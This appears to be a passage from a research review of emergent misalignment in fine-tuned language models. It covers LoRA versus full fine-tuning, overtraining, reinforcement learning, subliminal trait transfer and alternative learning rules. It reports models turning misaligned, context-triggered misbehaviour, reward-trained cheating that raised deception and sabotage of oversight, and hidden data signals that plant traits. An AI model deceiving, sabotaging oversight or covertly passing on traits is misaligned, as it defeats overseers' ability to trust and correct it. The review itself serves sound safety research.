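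The bad behaviour can also remain in the model, tied to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt, and the model gave misaligned answers under system prompts as harmless as "You are a direct, honest assistant". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with prompts built around an invented "quarantine" token. Before training on risky advice, several test prompts with and without quarantine cues gave the same low rate of misalignment. Afterwards, every quarantine cue raised the rate, and even prompts that negated the quarantine instruction often triggered the bad behaviour.

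## Does the training method change how far the lesson spreads?

The experiments in the previous section kept gradient descent and interfered with what the model could represent. Researchers can also keep the starting model and the data fixed and vary how gradient descent runs: how many weights it can change, how long it continues, how large its steps are, and whether the model learns from example answers or from a reward. These methods all follow the gradient, so none of them tests a truly different update rule. But if spillover depended only on the starting model and the data, they should all produce about the same amount of it.

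### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure coding examples, once with LoRA at rank 32 and once with full fine-tuning. Both runs used the same starting weights and prompt template and made a single pass through the data. For comparison, they trained matching models on secure answers to the same coding requests.

After LoRA training, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. Only the LoRA models gave clearly more misaligned answers than their counterparts trained on secure code. For the instruction-tuned model, that gap was 3.3 percentage points with LoRA (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3) and 0.2 points with full fine-tuning (the interval included zero). The difference between the two methods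 held across four repeat runs.

Fully fine-tuned models often answer ordinary questions with code, which could hide misalignment by leaving little prose to judge. To check this, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a related coding model and prompted it to reason step by step. The share of prose rose from about 26% to 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data didn't produce the effect in the main model either.

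They then trained models with LoRA at several ranks and measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted along the misaligned persona direction. A positive cosine between the average shift and this direction means the shift pointed towards the persona, and a negative one means it pointed away.

| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Insecure code written | Cosine with persona direction |
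|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | about 10% | −0.10 |

The LoRA rows come from one run per rank, which is why rank 32 shows 5.1% here and 3.4% in the main comparison. The full fine-tuning figure for insecure code comes from a separate run.

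The negative cosine under full fine-tuning has little to do with the insecure code, so it is little evidence that insecure code pushed the model away from bad character. Over four runs, the cosine averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. The positive shift under LoRA is more informative, because LoRA on secure code hardly moved the model along the persona direction.

These results count against the simple claim that the lesson spreads because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. If that were true, training more weights should spread the lesson further, but rank-1 LoRA spread it furthest while training the fewest parameters of these methods. Weaker learning can't explain the low rate under full fine-tuning, since the fully fine-tuned models seem to have written more insecure code.

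The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but misaligned answers never rose above 1.1%.

The comparison is also hard to reconcile with a pure representation hypothesis, because the rate of misalignment differed tenfold even though the starting representations and the data were identical. It also doesn't fit the earlier kernel argument, which suggested that LoRA and full fine-tuning should spread a lesson about equally.

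The shape of a LoRA update may explain the discrepancy. At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column, so on input x the addition to a layer's output is

BA a(x) = (A · a(x)) B.

The term in brackets is a single number, so training changes the layer's output along the same direction, B, for every input, and only the amount varies. The layer can learn to add little of B for some inputs, but it can't add one direction for Python code and a different one for a question about dictators. If B helps produce insecure code and also shifts the model toward bad character, unrelated answers will get some of that shift too. A higher rank gives the layer more directions, and full fine-tuning removes the limit on rank.

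The effect of rank also depends on the model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, LoRA training on insecure code made no more than about 2% of answers misaligned at any rank.

### Distance and capacity

Full fine-tuning doesn't always keep the lesson narrow. When Drake and Eberstadt used it to train the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was about 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model. After training on good medical advice, it was 1%.

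Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for how explicit the harm was, to test whether bad medical advice spreads more than insecure code because it is more openly harmful. Insecure code was rated least explicit, which fits that explanation, but among the three advice datasets, less explicit harm went with more misalignment. Training on medical advice, the least explicit of the three, made 21.7% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 6.4% for extreme-sports advice, the most explicit.

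They propose instead that spillover depends on how far the training task lies from the model's general misbehaviour and on the method's capacity, meaning how freely it can change the weights. If the task is far away, as insecure code seems to be for Qwen, a high-capacity method can build a separate mechanism for it. A low-capacity method can't, so it uses the existing persona, which helps a little with insecure code. If the task is close, as bad medical advice seems to be, learning it makes the model broadly misaligned under either method.

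Checks during training support the first part of this account. Under full fine-tuning on insecure code, at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned at any checkpoint, even at step 11, when the model still answered mostly in prose. So the model probably didn't adopt the persona early and drop it later.

Drake and Eberstadt also kept only the largest components of the full weight change. For insecure code, the reduced change never pointed towards the persona, however few components they kept. For medical advice, misalignment rose steadily as they put components back, so the behaviour there depends on a high-rank weight change.

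Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is weakest in how it establishes distance. The direct measure barely separated medical advice from code, so they infer distance mostly from the results it is supposed to explain. GPT-4o also seems to be a counterexample, because Wang and colleagues made it broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they have no way to measure that. The theory is hard to refute if the distance can be chosen after the outcome is known. It would be more convincing if someone measured the distances in several models before fine-tuning and then predicted which ones full fine-tuning would misalign.

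The account predicts that bad medical advice should also spread under LoRA, which Drake and Eberstadt didn't test. Other groups' models support this prediction, including the much smaller Qwen model that Haseeb and Tahir trained on medical advice.

### How long training lasts

The number of training steps matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA for the open models. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

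GPT-4o met that standard, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B met it in both training runs. Three more met it in one run, and the other seven never did. Larger models tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. The 3.4% that Drake and Eberstadt found in a 32-billion-parameter model is consistent with these results, because an effect that small on eight selected questions could easily disappear in an average over 240 prompts.

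Schreiber and Goldstein then looked at when the misalignment appeared. A training run lasted about 40 steps, and they saved the model at regular intervals. In each of the seven affected runs, they found the last saved version that wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Stopping training there would have kept an average of 93% of the model's final skill at writing insecure code, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two. In one DeepSeek run, the model had reached 93% by step 8, and misalignment rose sharply afterwards.

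They conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining, in which the model learns the narrow task first and the broad behaviour later. The order is clear enough in their data, but there are reasons to doubt that the spread itself starts late.

The probability of misaligned answers can shift long before the model starts to write them, so an effect can exist before it is statistically significant. Nadaf calculated that shift at the first training step, and the result predicted which questions' answers would later shift most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The pattern had formed by step 20 and hardly changed up to step 375. So unrelated answers begin to change immediately, even if little of the early change is specific to bad intent.

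Stopping training early may also hide the misalignment instead of preventing it, depending on the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek did about as well as its secure-code counterpart.

How often a model writes insecure code is a coarse measure of how much it has learned. It can do so almost every time while its loss on the exact training answers is still falling. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the drop in log loss. Training that continues after the coding score levels off may therefore still be teaching the model the task.

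Other results from Schreiber and Goldstein fit the idea of late onset less well. All 12 open models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. On average, the misalignment appeared when they had acquired only 39% of the narrow skill, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of that skill. The misalignment test includes questions about harm and safety, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself. They also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In one run on insecure code, Llama-3.1-70B had made no measurable progress on the coding task at the last checkpoint before its truthfulness declined.

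Their experiment with the learning rate provides better evidence that the method matters. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they trained it with 3% of the default learning rate instead. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The starting model, the data and the narrow skill were nearly the same, so the size of the steps must account for most of the difference in spillover. But they tried only one reduced rate.

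### Searching for a narrower solution

Smaller steps could reduce spillover in two ways. They might lead training to a different solution, in which the model learns the skill without the broad misbehaviour. Or they might just move the model less far along the same path.

Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the schedule of step sizes to look for different solutions. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, while others repeatedly raised and lowered them. Temporarily increasing the step size can move a network from one low-loss region to another, so different schedules might have reached solutions in which the lesson spread less.

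To detect such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on unrelated questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest difference in alignment they found was 16 or 17 points with only 24 questions, but about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so the larger figure was mostly noise. Training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84 across the runs on the larger set, meaning that models that had learned the financial advice better tended to be more misaligned.

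The reduced learning rate that worked for GPT-4o may therefore have stopped the model earlier on the usual path. But Zhang and colleagues tested schedules on only one model and one dataset, and lessons from advice data seem to spread more readily than lessons from code. The training curves from different schedules also ended up looking much alike, which suggests that the schedules didn't lead to very different solutions.

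Narrower solutions exist, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed by penalizing selected features. Changing the schedule alone did not lead gradient descent to one, because the loss also had to penalize the broad solution.

### A reward instead of examples

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on code, health, law and car maintenance. The model received a score for each answer it wrote, rather than example answers as in supervised fine-tuning. A grader model rewarded incorrect answers in some runs and correct answers in others.

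The models rewarded for incorrect answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues evaluated the last version of each model that gave fewer than 5% incoherent answers, and still found significant misalignment in many of the domains. These models sometimes adopted other characters, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning, and did so on far more prompts than models rewarded for correct answers.

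In its basic form, this kind of training changes the weights by

Δθ = η Σ R(y) ∇ log p(y | prompt; θ),

where y is an answer the model has written and R(y) is its reward, usually measured against the average. Apart from the factor R(y), each term is the step that supervised fine-tuning would take to make the model imitate y. So although the reward is a single number, the update also contains information from the answer, and that answer comes from the model itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally.

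Safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became when it learned from examples. Under reinforcement learning, however, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when it generates its own training answers. If it seldom writes malicious answers, there are few to reinforce.

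The two methods were tested on different models, so the results don't show which spreads a lesson further. They do show that a model can become broadly misaligned without training on bad answers written by another model. But rewarding bad behaviour doesn't always cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also studied a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

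### Is the broad solution cheaper?

Gradient descent may tend toward the broad solution because a small change of weights in that direction lowers the loss a lot. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability.

Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B slightly along the persona direction and measured how quickly its loss on the training answers changed. Before fine-tuning, the slope of the loss on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona made those answers more probable. Along a random direction, the slope was near zero. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the persona's slope was only −0.004. They take this to mean that the persona is a useful shortcut at the start of training, and that full fine-tuning makes it redundant by building a separate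 mechanism for the task.

However, the slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% of the value for insecure code. Most of the benefit is therefore unrelated to security flaws. LoRA training on secure code didn't move the model towards the persona, even though the shortcut was available. Like the steering test by Wang and colleagues, the probe doesn't account for the size of the weight change that training would need.

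Drake and Eberstadt then measured the slope in four models after full fine-tuning and compared it with how misaligned each had become.

| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rank the four datasets in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The paper describes the slope as a tentative way to predict risk, but the slopes come from models that had already been trained, so they could be a consequence of the misalignment. The probe also missed a clear case, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice, where the slope was only 0.013 although about 24% of the model's answers were misaligned.

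Nadaf tested another reason a broad change might be easy to make. The original model's loss may hardly depend on which character the model plays. If so, the loss would be nearly flat along the weight changes that produce misalignment, and the weights could drift from one character to another. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, but along a flat direction it rises more slowly at first, with an exponent above 2.

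He took eight directions in weight space from the changes that had made three published models misaligned, and measured how a behavioural loss rose as the original model's weights moved along them. The loss rose with distance to the power 2.001, compared with 2.002 for random directions, so none of the eight was flat. When he planted a flat direction as a check, his method correctly returned 4.00, so it would probably have found a real one. The loss also curved upwards 6.9 times as steeply along the misalignment directions as along random ones.

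Steep curvature may sound like evidence that the broad solution is expensive, but it can mean the reverse. Suppose the behavioural loss is half the squared change in some output f. If the weights move a distance s along a direction v of length 1, the loss is about

½ (∇f · v)² s².

The curvature is (∇f · v)², the square of how much the output changes per unit of movement. In the two-topic example, the medical request's features of 3 and 1 give curvatures of 9 for the shared weight and 1 for the medical weight. The shared weight therefore needs to move less than the medical weight to produce the same change in output. By the same formula, seven times the curvature means that behaviour changes about 2.6 times as much for the same movement of the weights.

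Nadaf's measurement rules out drift along a flat valley. It is compatible with a broad solution that needs only small weight changes because those changes have large effects. It can't confirm this second explanation, because he chose the directions from weight changes that gradient descent had already made. Gradient descent tends to move weights that strongly affect the output, so the changes from almost any fine-tuning might show steep curvature. Nadaf didn't test directions from a model trained on harmless data, which would show whether the steepness is specific to misalignment.

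## Can a gradient update carry a trait the data do not mention?

Insecure code and bad medical advice suggest a careless or malicious author, so a model could generalize broadly from them by learning that character. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible trace of it. This is the strongest case for the update-rule hypothesis, because the data seem to contain nothing that could activate a shared representation of bad character. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

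### A preference learned from numbers

The standard experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on these numbers without the owl instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. They also fine-tune a control student on numbers that the same model wrote without the owl instruction.

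*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the student, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Cloud and colleagues also tested misalignment as the trait, and they used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

The effect replicates, but not in every model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained students on 10,000 number lists each and found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. When the Qwen teacher's instruction praised Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers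 named those animals less often than the control did.

The signal in the numbers is faint. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. Training on those answers made a student from the same base model better at counting letters, though it stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

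### Why matching outputs moves the student towards the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights help. Suppose that the teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss L, which could be low when the model names owls:

Δ_T = −η_T g, where g = ∇L(θ₀).

The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as number prompts. Let J be the table of derivatives of those outputs, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. Under a squared loss, backpropagation carries this error back through the same table, so the student's step is

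Δ_S = η_S JᵀJ Δ_T.

This step changes the student's score on the teacher's loss by

g · Δ_S = −(η_S/η_T) Δ_Tᵀ JᵀJ Δ_T = −(η_S/η_T) ‖JΔ_T‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order a small step towards the teacher's outputs can't raise the teacher's own loss. The step lowers that loss unless the teacher's training left every output on the number prompts unchanged. The argument holds even if the number prompts have nothing to do with owls.

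The usual language-model loss gives the same sign. Training on sampled numbers adds noise, but the average step is still in the right direction. Filtering the samples could bias the average step.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the effect without any language. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a network with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A teacher network trains only on the digits. A student network starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student then classifies digits much better than chance, although its training included no digits or labels. The two sets of outputs have separate final weights, so training on the extra outputs can improve digit classification only by changing the layers they share.

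Li, Ying and colleagues express the same result with kernels. One kernel describes how the teacher's digit training changed the extra outputs, and the other describes how matching those outputs changes the student's digit answers. If the teacher and student start from the same weights and each take one step, the second kernel is the transpose of the first, so their product can't be negative. Over many steps, the weights drift and other training examples interfere, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

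### Other update rules give the same guarantee

The published theorem assumes gradient descent, but the proof doesn't need it. Suppose that both models multiply their gradients by the same fixed, symmetric, positive-definite matrix P, the metric of their update rule. The two steps become

Δ_T = −η_T P g and Δ_S = η_S P JᵀJ Δ_T.

Because P is symmetric, gᵀP = (Pg)ᵀ = −Δ_Tᵀ/η_T. The change in the teacher's loss is therefore

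gᵀ P JᵀJ Δ_T η_S = −(η_S/η_T) ‖JΔ_T‖²,

which is again minus a square. Positive-definiteness ensures that the teacher's own step lowers its loss, so that it has a trait to pass on.

If the two models use different metrics, the two halves of the expression no longer match and the change can have either sign. The two-topic example shows this. The teacher learns bad medical advice in one step from the request (3, 1, 0). The student is not trained on that request, but takes one step, with a learning rate of 0.1, towards the teacher's output on a third request, (1, −2, 0). Each model uses either the delta rule or the version that cuts the shared weight's step to one ninth.

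| Teacher's rule | Student's rule | Student's output on the medical request |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | Delta rule | +0.010 |
| Delta rule | Shared weight's step cut | −0.017 |
| Shared weight's step cut | Delta rule | −0.083 |
| Shared weight's step cut | Shared weight's step cut | +0.139 |

A positive output means the student has moved towards bad medical advice. The student does this whenever the two rules match and, in this example, moves away whenever they differ.

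So the guarantee depends on the teacher and student sharing weights and an update rule, and plain gradient descent is only one such rule. Subliminal learning is therefore weaker evidence that gradient descent in particular makes narrow training change a model broadly. The theorem also doesn't cover Adam, because Adam rescales the update to each weight by that weight's recent gradients, which differ between teacher and student.

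Most of the number experiments fall outside the theorem for another reason. Their teacher has the same weights as the student, with an instruction added to its prompt, so the teacher's weight update Δ_T is zero. Fine-tuned teachers, which the theorem does cover, also pass on traits.

### How much of the transfer depends on shared weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differ in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student.

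| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because pretraining on data in a different order produces different weights before the student starts to learn. Transfer was much stronger in that row, but it was above chance in every row. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. So shared weights strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it.

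Something other than identical weights must carry the trait between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that teacher and student need the same internal structures linking a preference to small shifts in the numbers. Models with identical weights would share those structures, but training on similar text might sometimes produce them in different models too. That would be a form of shared representation.

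The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Tang and colleagues tested 15 points in pretraining, each time starting the teacher and student from the same weights. Transfer was weak at the early points and rose sharply later, even though the early teachers had learned their preference almost perfectly. The training method was the same throughout, so the increase must come from what the model had learned during further pretraining.

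In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace much of the effect to a single direction in the models' activity. The owl or cat instruction shifts the teacher's activity along this direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activity similarly. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost nothing of the trait. Resetting the student's activity along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The trait mostly failed to transfer for animals whose direction couldn't change the original model's preference.

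These results make subliminal learning look less like a pure effect of the update rule. The numbers mean nothing to a reader, but a direction already in the model influences which numbers it writes, and gradient descent can recover that direction from the numbers. Subliminal learning still shows that a trait can spread through a representation without the model inferring anything from the meaning of its training data.

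In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They drew numbers at random and used a first-order formula to estimate how training on each one would change the model's favourite animal. When they then trained a fresh copy of the model with selected numbers left out of the loss, its favourite animal changed. The information about the animal came from the choice of numbers, which they made using the model's own gradients. The most effective numbers differed even between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The result is preliminary, but it comes close to showing directly that updates on meaningless data can shift an unrelated answer in a predictable direction.

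### The optimiser and the number of trained weights

Blank and colleagues also found that the optimiser matters. Their Qwen student learned the trait when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, although both reached a similarly low training loss. They traced the difference to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate a plain gradient step and obscure the trait's weak signal. At face value, this is what the update-rule hypothesis predicts, because the spillover changed with the rule while the model, data and training loss stayed nearly the same.

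But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate. Either the larger Qwen model needs Adam for the trait to transfer, or Blank and colleagues didn't find the right settings for plain gradient descent. The optimiser clearly affects how easily the trait transfers, but the evidence that it can prevent transfer altogether is weak.

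Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) used one learning rate throughout and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng (*Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, 2026) tuned the rate for each rank, and the lowest ranks then transferred the trait well. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples, but they succeeded with far more data, up to a million examples for full fine-tuning. Forty passes through the same 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

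Feng's result suggests that more varied data might have changed the outcome of Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, in which full fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure coding examples caused almost no misalignment. Nobody has tested this for insecure code. The pattern with rank did not hold when Feng trained on selected pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of number lists. In that case, higher ranks transferred the trait more strongly.

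Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the trait often appears only when the test prompt resembles the training prompt, has held up better. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 12.9% with an empty one. The original model named them 8.9% of the time. The prompt's effect is unsurprising given the first-order formula, since two inputs that begin with the same words have more similar representations. At least in this model, then, subliminal learning spreads a trait less broadly than one would expect from the word "trait".

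### The first step on insecure code

Subliminal learning shows that an update can carry a trait the data do not mention, but not how much of emergent misalignment arises this way. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step bear on that question more directly. For each kind of training data, he computed the cosine between Adam's first step and the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned answers. A positive cosine means the step moves the model towards those answers.

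| Direction of the first step | Cosine with the preference for misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary helpful chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with the link between request and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |

A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it is thousands of times larger than the value for a random direction. Every real text Nadaf tried moved the model's preference towards the misaligned answers.

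Insecure code pushed the model slightly more than the teaching version did. The extra push was about 7% of what the two shared. It appeared in 69% of the 75 groups of questions, and the average difference was far too large to be chance. This part of the update fits the representation hypothesis, because the two versions differed only in framing.

The shared push is a poor explanation for emergent misalignment, because harmless chat produces a similar push and training on it doesn't usually make a model misbehave. The weight changes in three published misaligned models also pointed towards the misaligned answers five to seven times less than a first training step on insecure code did. The first step therefore does little to explain why some training makes a model malicious.

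### Bad data spread over four domains

Nadaf tested whether narrow training changes a model broadly because the model infers something about the data's author or because side effects accumulate. The test compared joint training on 230,447 tokens of bad data from four domains with the sum of four weight changes, each trained on one domain's share. Two measures supported opposite explanations.

He measured the results in nats, a unit of log-probability in which a gain of 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the summed weight changes did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). But it raised the log-probability of aligned answers by about 21.8 nats more than the summed changes did. The preference for misaligned over aligned answers was therefore 9.2 nats lower with joint training, so by that measure joint training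 did less harm.

The positive figure came from the measure Nadaf had chosen in advance, but it doesn't show that the model inferred anything about an author. Adding separately trained weight changes together generally works badly, and here the sum raised misaligned answers less than three of the four single-domain models did. Joint training can find changes that suit all four domains at once, so it could beat the sum even without such an inference.

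A mixture of harmless data provides a better baseline. With the same amount of data and the same spread, it raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, compared with 128.2 for the bad mixture, so most of the increase did not depend on bad content. But the judge rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one, so the remaining 13.0 nats seem to matter most for behaviour. The bad mixture was also 6.3 nats ahead on the preference between answers.

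That comparison shows that bad content matters, but it can't show that spreading the content over more domains does. When only two domains were combined, finance and sport exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 6.0 nats, while both pairs that included code showed no gain. The judge's highest rate, 41.0%, came from the code and finance pair, not from the mixture of all four domains.

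## Would local learning rules follow the same low-cost directions?

All the training methods discussed so far compute their weight changes from the gradient. Neuroscientists have proposed many other update rules, because backpropagation seems hard for a brain to carry out. Most of this research uses small networks and doesn't address emergent misalignment, but it can help show whether another rule would favour the same low-cost directions, the weight changes that lower the training loss a lot for their size. In the two-topic example, the lowest-cost direction for gradient descent mainly changes the shared weight.

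### What each rule computes

Take a network with one output. Under backpropagation, the returning signal at a hidden layer is

g = s ⊙ (Wᵀ g⁺).

Here g⁺ is the returning signal at the next layer up, and W holds the weights that connect the two layers. The list s gives how much each unit's activity changes when its input changes, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. As before, each connection changes in proportion to the output error, the returning signal and the arriving activity. Wᵀ is difficult for a brain because the backward pathway would need an exact copy of the forward weights, and the copy would have to change whenever they did.

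*Feedback alignment* replaces the copy with a fixed matrix F of random numbers, so the signal becomes

r = s ⊙ (F r⁺).

Lillicrap and colleagues introduced the rule in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014). *Direct feedback alignment* also stops passing the error back layer by layer. It sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through a fixed random list z, which gives r = s ⊙ z. According to the usual explanation, described in *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020), random feedback works because the forward weights gradually come to resemble the feedback weights, which moves the rule's steps closer to the gradient.

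Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. In the error-modulated version that Bordelon and Pehlevan study, the change is also proportional to the square of the output error, so the network learns more from examples it gets wrong. Because the error is squared, a given example changes the hidden layers in the same way whether the output is too high or too low. Only the output layer, which uses the delta rule, responds to the sign of the error.

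In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring one. During training, the input and correct output stay fixed while the hidden activity settles into a pattern that makes the prediction errors small. Each connection then changes by the product of the settled activity at one end and the remaining error at the other. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* calls this process of settling the activity before changing the weights "prospective configuration", and reports that it causes less interference than backpropagation.

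| Rule | Source of the learning signal at a hidden unit | Information needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Next layer, through a copy of the forward weights | All the later weights, exactly |
| Feedback alignment | Next layer, through fixed random weights | The next layer's learning signals |
| Direct feedback alignment | Output error, through fixed random weights | The output error |
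| Error-modulated Hebbian | The unit's own activity, scaled by the error | The size of the output error |
| Predictive coding | The unit's own prediction error, after settling | Predictions from neighbouring layers |

The first three rules differ only in the returning signal, which affects the kernel's signal agreement. Predictive coding also changes the representation similarity, because the settled activity differs from what the input alone would produce.

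Timing also matters if the learner is a real brain. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) models feedback alignment with signals that take time to travel. In this model, a moderate delay between the activity and the error signal arriving at a connection does little harm, but learning fails if the two no longer overlap in time.

### The metric theorem

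These rules look very different, but a theorem suggests they have something in common. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that if a small update lowers the loss, one can always write it as

Δθ = −M∇L,

where M is a symmetric, positive-definite matrix. This is a gradient step reweighted by a metric.

The proof constructs the matrix. Let y = −∇L be the direction of steepest descent and d the update that the rule makes. A small update lowers the loss when y · d > 0, which means that the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Now take

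M = ddᵀ / (y · d) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions at right angles to y. Multiplying y by M makes every term in the sum vanish and leaves exactly d. To see that M is positive-definite, take any non-zero v. The quantity vᵀMv is a sum of squares, and it could be zero only if v were at right angles to d and to every uᵢ. But a vector at right angles to every uᵢ is a multiple of y, and y is not at right angles to d.

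The theorem covers a wide class of rules because improvement doesn't have to be steady. If performance improves over some window of time, Shoji and colleagues apply the argument to the average loss over that window. In their example, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment. Its loss sometimes rose from one step to the next, but the average fell. The theorem also applies to learners that never compute a gradient, such as evolution strategies, as long as they improve.

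The theorem is too weak to show that every successful learner does gradient descent and must therefore spread lessons in the same way. Its proof uses the update d to build M, so M describes a step the rule has already taken and doesn't predict the next one. The uᵢ can be any vectors that span the right space, so infinitely many matrices fit the same step, and a different one may be needed at every step.

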